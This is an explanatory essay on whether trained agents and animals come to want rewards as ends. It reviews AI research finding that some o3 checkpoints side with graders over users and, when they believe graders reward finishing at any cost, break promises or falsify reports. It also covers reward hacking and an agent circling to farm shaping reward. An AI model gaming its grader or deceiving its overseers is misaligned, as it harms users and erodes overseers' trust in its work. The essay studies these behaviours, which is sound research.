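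In the simplest tests, the invented facts concerned programming style. In the programming language Python, a loop and a list comprehension are two ways to write the same step. One copy of a model learned that graders reward comprehensions while users want loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is then

grader gap = C(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − C(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

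where C is how often the model writes comprehensions rather than loops. If the first copy does so 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided equally strongly with users would score −50. A model that ignored both and just liked comprehensions would score 0.

The conflict between grader and user is essential because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might write them because it inferred that users like them too, or simply because the documents had mentioned them. Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with an invented European regulation as an authority the model had little reason to care about.

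They applied this to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The checkpoints came from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the regulation, the average gap stayed close to zero, so the models had not simply become more obedient to anyone with a preference.

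The same method gave a more worrying result for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then could not finish the task without it. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other believed the opposite. These beliefs had little effect on the early checkpoint but a large effect on the late one. A second test, in which the model would face bad consequences for refusing to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

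Checks on other models make it less likely that these models simply absorbed the documents about graders better than the ones about users. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please, so documents about users and leaders can evidently affect behaviour too. Separately, training gpt-oss-120b to hack its reward raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a version of the model Kimi K2.5 that had developed a weaker tendency to hack.

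Reinforcement learning may not have this effect in every run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after training on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or its tasks may have done less to encourage reasoning about graders. OpenAI's run may also have been unusual. Testing more runs with published checkpoints would help decide between these explanations.

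### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when reward-seeking should spread. On each attempt at a task, a network either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill, which is a way of doing that particular task. Let p be the probability that it reasons about reward, x its chance of success when it does, and y its chance of success when it doesn't. Expected reward is then

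J = p × x + (1 − p) × y.

One simple way to model training is to move each quantity in the direction that raises J. If we measure p, x and y in log-odds, which keeps them between 0 and 1, the forces on them are

on reward-seeking: p(1 − p)(x − y)

on its skill: p × x(1 − x)

on the local skill: (1 − p) × y(1 − y).

Suppose the network reasons about reward in 1 percent of its attempts. It succeeds 80 percent of the time when it does and 40 percent when it doesn't. The force on reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.004. The force on the local skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24, which is 60 times as large. The local skill will probably catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and then reward-seeking has no advantage. Reward-seeking can still prevail on a single task if its advantage is large enough, if the local skill is slow to improve, or if the network improves very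 quickly at seeking reward.

Additional tasks shift the balance toward reward-seeking. Suppose that when the network becomes more inclined to reason about reward on one task, 60 percent of that increase carries over to each of the other tasks, while local skills don't carry over at all. With 101 tasks, the force on reward-seeking is 1 + 100 × 0.6 = 61 times as large, about equal to the force on the local skill. If the network had initially reasoned about reward only 0.1 percent of the time, it would have needed about 1,000 tasks. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in its simulations, where the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

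The result also holds in simulations where tasks differ in difficulty and more similar tasks share more learning. It assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that this reasoning carries over to other tasks at least as well as local skills do. Nobody has yet established either assumption for a large training run.

Readers of the post also objected that a model that works out that its grader rewards passing tests still has to write code that passes them, so reward-seeking may depend on local skill. Reasoning about the grader also takes effort, and training might instead favour getting better at coding. The post does consider a version in which reward-seeking benefits from improvements in local skill. Reward-seeking spreads more easily in that version because local skill can no longer catch up. The outcome would then depend on whether the extra reward outweighs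 the effort of the extra reasoning, and with a good grader there may be almost no extra reward to gain.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, which also appears in the equations above. If two motives bring the same extra reward, the one the network already acts on more often will grow faster, since training has more examples of it to reinforce. What a model learned before reinforcement learning could therefore determine which motive drives a behaviour, even when the final behaviour is the same.

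Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) offers a more ambitious framework for explaining why some traits become more common in training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a method, Trait Selection Decomposition, that measures the pressures responsible, and tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward, even if total computation stays the same.

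The best way to remove a trait depends on which training pressure produced it. A model might mention its grader more often because doing so earns reward, because such mentions tend to occur in long stretches of reasoning that earn reward for other reasons, or because the habit has spread from a different task. A better grader would help in the first case but might not in the other two.

### Training for beneficial traits

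Like reward-seeking, honesty works across many tasks, at least where graders reward it, and so does concern for the user. If training on varied tasks favours broad dispositions in general, developers might be able to choose which one generalises.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. In one kind of scenario, a model has to admit uncertainty rather than overstate a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small amount of these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and the same amount of training compute.

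The model with the additional material did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking and harmful advice, among other things. If the material had made no difference, we would expect that number to be about half. The benchmarks overlap, so they aren't 53 independent tests, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

The best evidence that something broad had changed came from narrower training. A model that practised beneficial behaviour only in conversations about health also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health. Another model, whose practice material excluded health and science, still improved on health. This broad improvement looks very unlike the maze agents' attachment to particular shapes, or a shard that is active only where reward formed it.

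The improvements were also fairly durable. Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character had less effect on it than on the comparison model, though both responded equally well to prompts that asked for helpful health advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two models to give bad medical advice. The one with beneficial-trait training worsened much less outside medicine. But the other model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

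Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiment with public models and their own data. It worked on GPT-OSS-20B after 100 training steps of 32 prompts each, with 16 attempts per prompt. The effects were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

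These findings seem to conflict with those from o3, but both could be right. A model that has learned to please graders would also become more honest if graders started to reward honesty, and would do well on benchmarks that resemble grading. This would also count as broad generalisation. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, distinguishes training that changes a model's actions from training that changes its motivations. Jagadeesh and colleagues show a change in actions across a wide range of situations, which is good whatever its cause, but they have not yet shown a change in motivation.

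Højmark's method could help test whether beneficial-trait training makes a model value honesty for its own sake. Researchers could take a model that had this training and its comparison model, and teach copies of each that graders reward breaking promises while developers want honesty, or the reverse. If the first model values honesty for its own sake, its honesty should depend less on what graders reward than the comparison model's does. If it depends just as much, the model has probably learned that honesty is rewarded.

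### Wanting in networks

The strongest of these tests resemble experiments that devalue a rat's sugar. Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader, then check whether it still writes loops. If its behaviour changes with the belief, a fixed habit of writing loops can't explain it. Even a high benchmark score can't rule out such a habit.

In the maze experiments, the agents reached their preferred objects through mazes they had never seen, so they had learned more than a sequence of movements. But an agent could do this by heading for whatever looks most like a cross, without representing the cross as an outcome worth having. "Preference" is the right word for what Brown and Young measured because it implies little about why an agent chooses one object over another.

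Even a large grader gap does not show why a model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both a model that values approval for itself and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, perhaps by avoiding changes to its parameters. A model might also have learned a general rule to meet whatever scoring criteria it knows about. Its behaviour would then follow its beliefs about the grader in familiar kinds of task, but it might not try to find out how an unfamiliar task was scored. One way to test for this would be to let models look up the scoring rules, but only by giving up some progress on the task.

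None of these experiments addresses whether a model feels any desire. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for high-level features inside a model that help cause its behaviour and stay partly the same across environments. Researchers can look for motivations in this sense without deciding whether models have feelings.

Researchers can supplement tests of behaviour by looking inside a network, but they may find awareness rather than motivation. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 and detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. A model that noticed its grader and then did what the user asked would set off that monitor but would not side with the grader in Højmark's test.

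## Whether a learned want is an end or still a means

A rat that works for a light may want the light, or it may want the sugar that used to follow. Hull's theory implies that the rat wants only the sugar, while Rigoli thinks it can come to want the light for its own sake. Devaluing the sugar should help decide between these views, because a rat that treats the light only as a step in a plan to get sugar should stop working for the light.

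### Working for a light after the sugar turns bad

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, ran this test. They repeatedly showed rats a light followed by sugar water, then devalued the sugar by using lithium chloride to make it sickening. Next they introduced a lever that turned on the light but never delivered sugar. Rigoli recounts that the rats pressed it anyway. The rats had never used the lever while the sugar was still good, so the pressing could not have been a habit left over from then.

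Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, got the same result from 11 rats and flavoured sugar pellets. They made the pellets sickening for some of the rats, continuing until those rats refused to eat them. In the test, either a lever or a chain turned on the cue that had come before the pellets, and the other turned on a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the pellet cue than for the control cue (p = 0.043), and devaluing the pellets made no detectable difference. The researchers had also removed the food cup, so a rat planning to eat had little reason to use the lever or chain.

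An experiment with 11 rats could easily miss a moderate effect. Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010) tested 27 rats, using three seconds of darkness as the cue for food, in *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*. Devaluation had no significant effect here either, but the p-value was 0.11, so a modest effect remains possible. Twelve control rats had experienced only the darkness and another 12 only the food. Neither group significantly preferred the lever that switched off the lights, so the main group's preference came from the pairing.

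Burke's and Gerdjikov's rats probably knew that the pellets had become worthless, because they were given them again after first being sick and ate far fewer. This second exposure matters because Balleine and Dickinson's rats kept pressing for sugar water that had made them sick until they tasted it again. It is harder to rule out that Burke's and Gerdjikov's rats thought the pellets were bad only in the home cage, where they had been sick, and still good in the test chamber.

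### Cues that remain means

A second experiment by Burke and colleagues helps with that problem. It used two flavours of pellet that rats like equally, such as banana and grape. The rats first learned that one light meant banana and another meant grape. The researchers then added a noise to the banana light and a tone to the grape light, and gave banana pellets after both combinations.

The rats learned nothing new from the noise, so the banana light should have blocked learning about it. When the tone played, the grape light had led the rats to expect grape, but they got something just as good that tasted of banana. The tone should therefore have come to remind them of banana without gaining any general value of its own.

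Only five rats took part, but they worked for the tone about as much as for a fully trained cue, and more than for the noise. In a related study, Burke and colleagues found that rats stopped working entirely for a cue like the tone after the food was made sickening. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex also stopped working for that kind of cue, though they still worked normally for an ordinary one.

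Pressing a lever for a cue can therefore have at least two causes. A cue like the tone seems to be a means, since it loses its appeal when the food does. An ordinary cue also has a value that remains after the food loses its appeal. The related study also makes the home-cage explanation less likely, because rats evidently can apply what they learned about a sickening food elsewhere.

The basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what cues are worth, seems to matter for more than one kind of cue. Rats with damage there learned normally that a cue meant food but would not work to get the cue, whether or not the food had been devalued. Some of the damage spread into a neighbouring region, so Burke and colleagues could not be sure which region was responsible.

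Similar differences appear when rats don't have to press anything. If a cue comes on in one place and food arrives in another, some rats go to the cue (sign tracking) and others go to where the food will arrive (goal tracking). *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports that devaluing the food reduces only goal tracking. However, sign tracking is a Pavlovian response, and an animal can be drawn to something without planning to get it.

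If a cue is only a means, an animal should value it for the information it gives about food. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested this by changing the order of training. In one version, 22 rats heard one sound (say, a click) followed by another (a siren) 12 times, without food. Over the next four days, they heard the siren 48 times, each time followed by two sugar pellets. The rats later went to the food cup when they heard the click, so they had evidently connected it with food. Yet they did not press a lever to hear the click any more than to hear a control sound, although they did press for the siren.

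In the other version, 15 rats learned that the siren meant sugar before they heard the click followed by the siren. These rats worked for the click about as much as for the siren. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that a cue gains value when it comes before something that is already valuable. In the first version, the siren had no value yet when it followed the click, so the rats knew that the click led to food but did not seek the click.

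This suggests that rats work for cues mostly because of stored value, but the evidence is not conclusive. The rats in the first version pressed very little for either sound, and reviewers of *Preconditioned cues have no value* questioned whether lever pressing is a good test of stored value. They also asked why a value worked out by planning would not be enough to make rats press.

The first click does behave like a means in another test. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) found that rats' responses to such a cue depended on the food's current value (*Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*).

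### Second-order conditioning

Sharpe's second version is an example of second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains its power from another cue rather than directly from food or shock. Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla studied what happens to such cues when the food loses its value. In such experiments, a light first signals food, and then a tone signals the light without any food. The experimenter then devalues the food by sating the rats or making them sick. Rigoli reports that the rats stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

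Ross Rizley and Rescorla found the same pattern with shock. They removed the rats' fear of the light by presenting the light many times without shock, but the rats still feared the tone. In both cases, the cue further from the original reward or punishment depended on it less. Rigoli takes this to mean that the light was partly a means and partly an end, while the tone had become purely an end.

Temporal-difference learning explains the shock result without assuming that the rat has acquired a new end. Suppose the light has a value of −10 because of the shock, and the tone has reached −4 by coming before the light. The experimenter then presents the light alone until its value is 0. The tone's value is still −4, because it can change only when the rat hears the tone again. If the harmless light then follows the tone, with a learning rate of 0.2, the tone's value would go to −3.2 after one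 trial and about −0.4 after ten.

The tone's value in this example is out of date. An experimenter could check whether this happens in real rats by first removing their fear of the light, then playing the tone before the light several times. A control group would hear the tone alone equally often, because hearing it alone would also reduce fear. If fear of the tone fell faster in the first group, the tone's power would still depend on the light's value.

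Jacek Dębiec and colleagues reported in 2006 that extinguishing rats' fear of a first cue also reduced their fear of a second cue that had been paired with it. The second cue can apparently remind an animal of the first, and its response then depends on how it now regards the first. Details of the training probably determine whether fear of the second cue persists or declines with fear of the first.

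### Extinction and its limits

The main evidence for Hull's side is that conditioned reinforcers usually fade once the reward stops. Under this view, how long a want lasts depends on how fast the animal learns. Suppose a light has a value of 10. At a learning rate of 0.2, its value would fall below 0.5 after 14 presentations without food, but at a learning rate of 0.01 it would take about 300. A want that lasts for 100 unrewarded trials could belong to a slow learner that still treats the light as a sign of food.

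Gerdjikov and colleagues tested 36 rats in four daily half-hour sessions without food. On all four days, the rats preferred the lever that switched off the lights. But during the last three days of training, food had followed only a third of the dark periods. An animal used to missing food most of the time takes longer to notice that food has stopped coming, so the rats' persistence is not surprising.

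The rats also received amphetamine at various doses. It greatly increased pressing for the darkness on the first day but had no significant effect on later days, although the rats kept pressing. Gerdjikov and colleagues suggest that the rats' initial expectation of food faded quickly, while a more automatic tendency to press lasted longer. Their devaluation experiment did not confirm this, because making the food sickening did not reduce the effect of amphetamine.

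Extinguished responses can also return, either after a rest (spontaneous recovery) or in a different place (renewal). Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles showed renewal of fear in rats in 1979. A few unexpected shocks can also bring back an extinguished fear of a cue, even if the cue is absent during the shocks. Similarly, a rat that has lost a learned taste aversion, the kind experimenters use to devalue food, may avoid the taste again after a break.

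The usual explanation is that extinction adds new learning and leaves much of the old learning intact. Suppose a rat learns to give a light a value of 10 in one chamber. During extinction in a second chamber, it learns to subtract 10 there. When the light appears in the first chamber again, the subtraction doesn't apply, so the value is 10 again.

If a response returns, the animal has not necessarily acquired a new end. Someone who finds a café closed on several Sundays will stop going there on Sundays but may still go on Monday. She still wants coffee, and she has learned when she can get it there.

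Some learned wants last because the agent never finds out that anything has changed. In the 1950s Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier to avoid a shock. Many of the dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the experimenters switched off the shock, because a dog that always jumps never learns that staying is safe. Miller's acquired fear could persist in the same way if the rats always left the white compartment quickly.

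### A new end or a stale estimate

A stale estimate is a cached value that was accurate when the agent learned it but became wrong when the world changed. In the devaluation experiments, the light never appeared with the sickening sugar. A rat with a cached value for the light therefore had no chance to correct it, and should have kept pressing even if the light was only a means. Parkinson's result is good evidence that the rats were not planning to get sugar, but it does not show that they wanted the light for itself.

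| What the light is to the rat | Once the sugar is sickening, before the light appears again | After very many presentations of the light without sugar |
|---|---|---|
| A step in a plan to get sugar | The rat does not work for it | The rat does not work for it |
| A cached estimate of later reward | The rat works for it | The rat gradually stops |
| A lasting end | The rat works for it | The rat still works for it |

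The last column is the better test if the experimenter also checks that the want does not return later or in another chamber, and includes a control group of rats that have seen the light equally often without food. On the evidence so far, simple conditioned reinforcers belong in the middle row because they fade.

Rigoli could object that ends need not last. Someone who loses interest in chess may still have once played it for its own sake. In his theory, the reward function bases the light's reward on its cached value, so when the cached value fades, the end fades too. This is consistent, but it means we can't use extinction to distinguish his view from ordinary caching.

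The remaining difference is whether the animal uses the number to make new plans. The proposed experiment with a chain and a lever would test this. Until someone runs it, "acquired end" is a possible description of Parkinson's rats, but not the only one.

A stale estimate of later reward is also mistaken if the reward no longer comes, but an end can't be mistaken in this way. If Allport's miser wants money for itself, he isn't wrong about anything just because he will never spend it. An experimenter can at least ask people what they expect the money to bring, but a miser who correctly says "nothing" may still be responding to a cached value that his beliefs do not affect.

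### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

Programmers who use reward shaping have a similar problem. They want the agent to treat progress as a means, but some bonuses turn it into an end. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and the agent receives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. As before, γ is the discount factor. The agent in effect receives credit for entering a promising situation and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole route that starts at s₀, the bonuses add up to

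[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate term cancels, so all routes from the same starting point gain or lose the same amount, and the best route without the bonus is still the best with it. This requires the potential to be 0 wherever a route ends.

An agent starts in an empty room next to a room with a lamp. A third room, beyond the lamp room, has sugar worth 10, and the episode ends there. γ is 0.9, and the potential is 5 in the lamp room and 0 in the others. Entering the lamp room from the start gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and leaving it in either direction gives a penalty of 5. The table compares this with a flat bonus of 4.5 for entering the lamp room and no penalty for leaving.

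| What the agent does | Sugar only | Sugar and potential-based bonus | Sugar and flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through the lamp room to the sugar | 9 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Walks in and out of the lamp room forever | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |

With the flat bonus, the agent does best if it never reaches the sugar. A flat bonus below about 2.1 would do no harm here, because walking in and out would no longer be the better choice. But Ng and colleagues proved that any bonus without their form will change the best behaviour in some environment, so a designer who does not know the environment cannot rely on a small flat bonus to be harmless.

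In the best-known example, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not at first penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. Suppose the program earns 0.1 for each metre closer. A circle 20 metres across brings the bicycle 20 metres closer and then takes it 20 metres back, so every lap earns 2. If the program also lost 0.1 for each metre away, a lap would earn nothing, apart from a small correction for discounting.

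Devaluation shows which of the two bonuses makes the lamp an end rather than a means. Suppose the sugar in the example becomes worth 0 and the agent knows it. With the potential-based bonus, both behaviours in the table are now worth 0, so the agent has no reason to visit the lamp, which was only ever a means to the sugar. With the flat bonus, walking in and out is still worth 23.7, so the lamp is an end for that agent.

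The stale estimate also has a formal counterpart. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for common learning methods, a potential-based bonus affects an agent's behaviour in the same way as adding the potentials to its initial value estimates. An agent that starts with an estimate of 5 for the lamp room may visit it often at first, but experience corrects the estimate. Experience will not correct a flat bonus, because the agent really does receive it. Conditioning works like a potential-based bonus if it only changes an animal's estimates, but it can work like a flat bonus if it changes the reward function.

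### A matching test for trained AI systems

A language model can learn to write software by receiving reward when its code passes automatic tests. Passing is normally a sign that the program works, but the model may come to care about passing whether or not the program works. Researchers could adapt the devaluation test to find out whether this has happened.

To find out whether a model trained to pass tests wants to pass them as an end or still as a means, researchers could give it a project whose tests are obsolete, so that a correct program would fail some of them. They would tell the model this and ask it questions to check that it understood. They would then keep its parameters fixed, which corresponds to testing a rat in extinction, and give it only enough time either to make the tests pass or to finish what the user needs. It would help to offer a way of passing the tests that never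 came up in training, such as an unfamiliar command, because a model that used it would not simply be repeating a habit. One control would be the same project with useful tests, and another would be a copy of the model from before this training.

If the model ignored the obsolete tests, passing tests would be a means for it, at least in that setting. If it kept trying to pass them, its behavior could have several explanations. It might not believe what the researchers had said, or it might expect a hidden grader to run the tests anyway, in which case passing them would still be a means to a good grade. Giving copies of the model opposed beliefs about graders could help check the second possibility.

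The next step is harder with a network than with a rat. Experience can correct a rat's estimate of a light's value without changing how much the rat likes sugar. Further training of a network makes any behaviour that lowers reward less likely, whether the network was pursuing an end or acting on an outdated estimate, so researchers can infer little about a behaviour's cause from the fact that retraining removes it. They could instead leave the parameters unchanged and give the model a long task in which it can observe that passing the obsolete tests repeatedly achieves nothing. A model acting on an outdated estimate should eventually stop trying to pass them, if it can learn from what happens during the task.

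Researchers should first try the procedure on small planning agents whose goals the researchers have set. Some agents would start with too high an estimate of the lamp room's value, and others would receive a fixed bonus for entering it. Both groups would head for the lamp when the sugar became worthless, but only those given the bonus should keep doing so after many visits.

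## Whether a want can change without new learning

A rat can keep working for a light that signalled sugar even after the sugar has become sickening, because nothing has yet corrected the light's stored value. Other wants change much faster. When an animal's bodily state changes, something it has always avoided can attract it at the next encounter. If this can happen without any new experience of the thing itself, some preferences that seem new are really old knowledge combined with a new need.

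### A lever that signalled disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with levers that slid into the cage, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, the rat got a squirt of sugar water through a tube in its mouth. After another, it got a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A third lever signalled nothing. Pressing the levers did not change what the rat received.

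After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected them with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never experienced sodium deficiency.

The next day the salt lever appeared again, but no salt followed. The rats went up to it the first time it appeared that day and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

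The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day, and this time they reacted to it as rats normally react to sugar. Once their sodium had returned to normal, they were much less attracted to the lever, even though they had not tasted the 9 percent solution again.

The rats therefore needed no new learning about salt or its lever, but they did rely on what they had learned before, since the lever that signalled nothing never attracted them. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may also have helped the rats treat a metal lever as attractive, but that would not explain why they chose the salt lever over the one that signalled nothing.

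### Why a stored value is not enough

Suppose the salt lever's cached value is still −1.3 when the lever first appears in the new state. The later values in the table come from the Rescorla–Wagner formula, with a learning rate of 0.2 and the assumption that salt is now worth 1.3 to the rat.

| Appearance of the lever during salt need | Cached value if no salt follows | Cached value if salt follows each time |
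|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −1.04 | −0.78 |
| 3 | −0.83 | −0.36 |
| 4 | −0.67 | −0.03 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 0.24 |

Without salt, the value rises slowly towards 0 but never becomes positive. Even if the rat got delicious salt every time, it should avoid the lever on the first four occasions.

Planning does not solve the problem if the rat judges salt by remembering how it tasted, because all its memories are of disgust. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the lever must bring to mind the saltiness itself, separately from how bad it used to taste, and that the brain then works out what saltiness is worth in the body's present state. This apparently doesn't take much deliberation, since in an earlier experiment they cite, rats whose neocortex had been removed still changed their responses when they came to need salt.

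### Incentive salience

Berridge's explanation relies on incentive salience, the pull ("wanting") that a reward or its cue exerts, as distinct from the pleasure ("liking") it gives. He puts "wanting" in quotation marks because it need not be conscious. In a study he describes, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Thirsty people then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces and less after angry ones, although their ratings of their own mood did not change. The faces had no such effect on people who were not thirsty.

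Evidence that "wanting" and "liking" are separate came from rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar water entered their mouths, as Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. (This is Terry Robinson. Mike Robinson ran the salt experiment.)

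Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned the idea into a formula. Let r be the learned value of the reward that a cue signals, and let κ (kappa) be a positive number that represents the current state of the body and brain. The pull of a cue that comes just before its reward is then either

r × κ or r + ln κ.

When the state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. Need raises κ and satiety lowers it. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt changes the pull of salt cues but not sugar cues.

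Multiplying the learned value by κ, a factor for the animal's current state, works when the state only strengthens or weakens a want. It fails for the salt lever, which has a learned value of −1.3. With a κ of 5, the lever's pull would become −6.5 and the rats would flee. Adding the natural logarithm of κ instead gives −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, so the lever attracts them at once, with no change in the learned value.

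Multiplying learned values by a negative number would also reverse their signs, but it would reverse the order of preference too. Suppose three strengths of salt solution have learned values of −0.5, −0.9 and −1.3. Adding 1.61 makes them 1.11, 0.71 and 0.31, so the mildest is still preferred. Multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting solution the most attractive, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

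Recordings from single brain cells fit the model. In an earlier experiment with tones instead of levers, cells in the ventral pallidum, a region that carries reward signals, fired strongly at a tone that signaled sugar but not at one that signaled very salty water. Once the rats needed salt, the cells fired at the salt tone at least as strongly as at the sugar tone, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt in that state.

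The model describes the change better than it explains it, because Zhang and colleagues chose a κ of 5 for illustration and nobody has measured κ separately from the behaviour it is meant to predict. Dayan and Berridge also point out that the brain has to know that the lever signals salt before it can apply the κ for salt, so a cached value alone would not be enough.

The fixed-drive view offers a simpler explanation. Under Keramati and Gutkin's rule, salt would be a punishment for a rat at its set point for sodium and a reward for a rat well below it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models rats' responses to the taste of salt with a drive of this kind. If this explanation is right, the rats wanted the right amount of sodium throughout. It requires them to know without experience that a salty taste means sodium,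 but their reaction to the salt once they needed it suggests that they do.

### When an animal still needs experience

The salt rats' behavior seems to conflict with the finding that other rats kept pressing a lever as before until they had eaten or drunk the reward in their new bodily state. Dayan and Berridge reconcile the two results, much as Balleine and colleagues explained theirs, by proposing that a cue's Pavlovian pull changes directly with the body's needs, but an animal may have to consume a reward to learn its value as a goal.

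Drug experiments support this distinction. Drugs that block dopamine weaken the pull of cues, but rats given these drugs can still learn what a reward is worth in a new state. Robinson and Berridge also cite evidence that rats needing salt for the first time did not perform actions that would have obtained it until they had tasted it again.

Other rats in need of salt did press more on a lever that had earned them salt. Robinson and Berridge reply that such a lever is also a cue for salt, so the rats may have been drawn to the lever itself. This is reasonable, and it fits Balleine's finding that sickness immediately reduced only the action closest to the reward. But it makes the distinction hard to test, because a lever is nearly always both a cue and something to act on.

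Daw and colleagues suggest instead that a rat can work out what a food is worth in a new state but is unsure of the answer, so its habits stay in control until it tastes the food. This uncertainty may affect a cue's pull less, because the rat does not have to consider whether an action will work. If they are right, rats with only brief training, and so no strong habit, should depend less on tasting the food first, whereas brief training should make no difference if goal values have to come from experience.

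Salt might be a special case, since rats recognise its taste so readily. But Burton and Balleine cite experiments in which rats learned cues for a nutritious drink while hungry, and those cues later motivated them when they were thirsty. A more demanding test would use a vitamin that rats cannot taste. Experimenters would teach rats that a lever signals a flavoured drink containing the vitamin, then make them deficient in it for the first time. The lever should not immediately become more attractive if such a change requires innate recognition of what the body lacks.

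It is also puzzling that need immediately changed how attractive the salt lever was, while other cues stayed attractive after their food had become sickening. Dayan and Berridge suggest that, after long training, an animal may expect something like "tasty food" rather than a particular food, much as someone who smells cooking in the street may feel hungry without knowing what the dish is. This general expectation could survive an aversion to one flavour. They also suggest that bodily needs may act directly on the circuits that set a cue's value, whereas an aversion only adds a new association that competes with the old one. Both ideas are plausible, but neither yet predicts which cues will change immediately.

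### Changing a want by stimulating the brain

In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers found that a weak electric current in the hypothalamus could make a well-fed rat eat, a rat that was not thirsty drink, or a male rat mate. The behaviour usually began soon after the current came on and stopped soon after it went off. The obvious interpretation was that each electrode switched on an innate circuit for hunger, thirst or sex.

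In 1968 Elliot Valenstein, Verne Cox and Jan Kakolewski cast doubt on the idea that stimulating one spot in the brain always produces the same drive. They took rats that reliably did one thing when stimulated, such as eating, and removed the food. They then turned the current on and off for many hours while the rats still had water to drink and wood to gnaw. Many of the rats gradually began to drink or gnaw instead, though the electrode and the current had not changed. When the food came back, they did the new behavior about as often as the old one.

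Rats that ate one food under electrical stimulation often failed to switch to another familiar food when the first was taken away, so they did not behave as if they were simply hungry. Valenstein concluded that the current did not produce a specific drive, and that experience helped to determine how the animal responded to it.

Roy Wise objected that the circuits for eating and drinking might lie close together. He found that the current needed to produce these behaviours could fall with repeated stimulation, so a rat might start drinking because a fixed circuit had become easier to trigger. If so, neither the circuits nor their objects were new. Valenstein's results show that the same current can come to produce a different behaviour, but they do not rule out Wise's explanation.

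Berridge and Valenstein later tested whether such stimulation made food more pleasant. According to Terry Robinson and Berridge, the stimulation made rats eat more but did not increase the facial reactions that indicate "liking".

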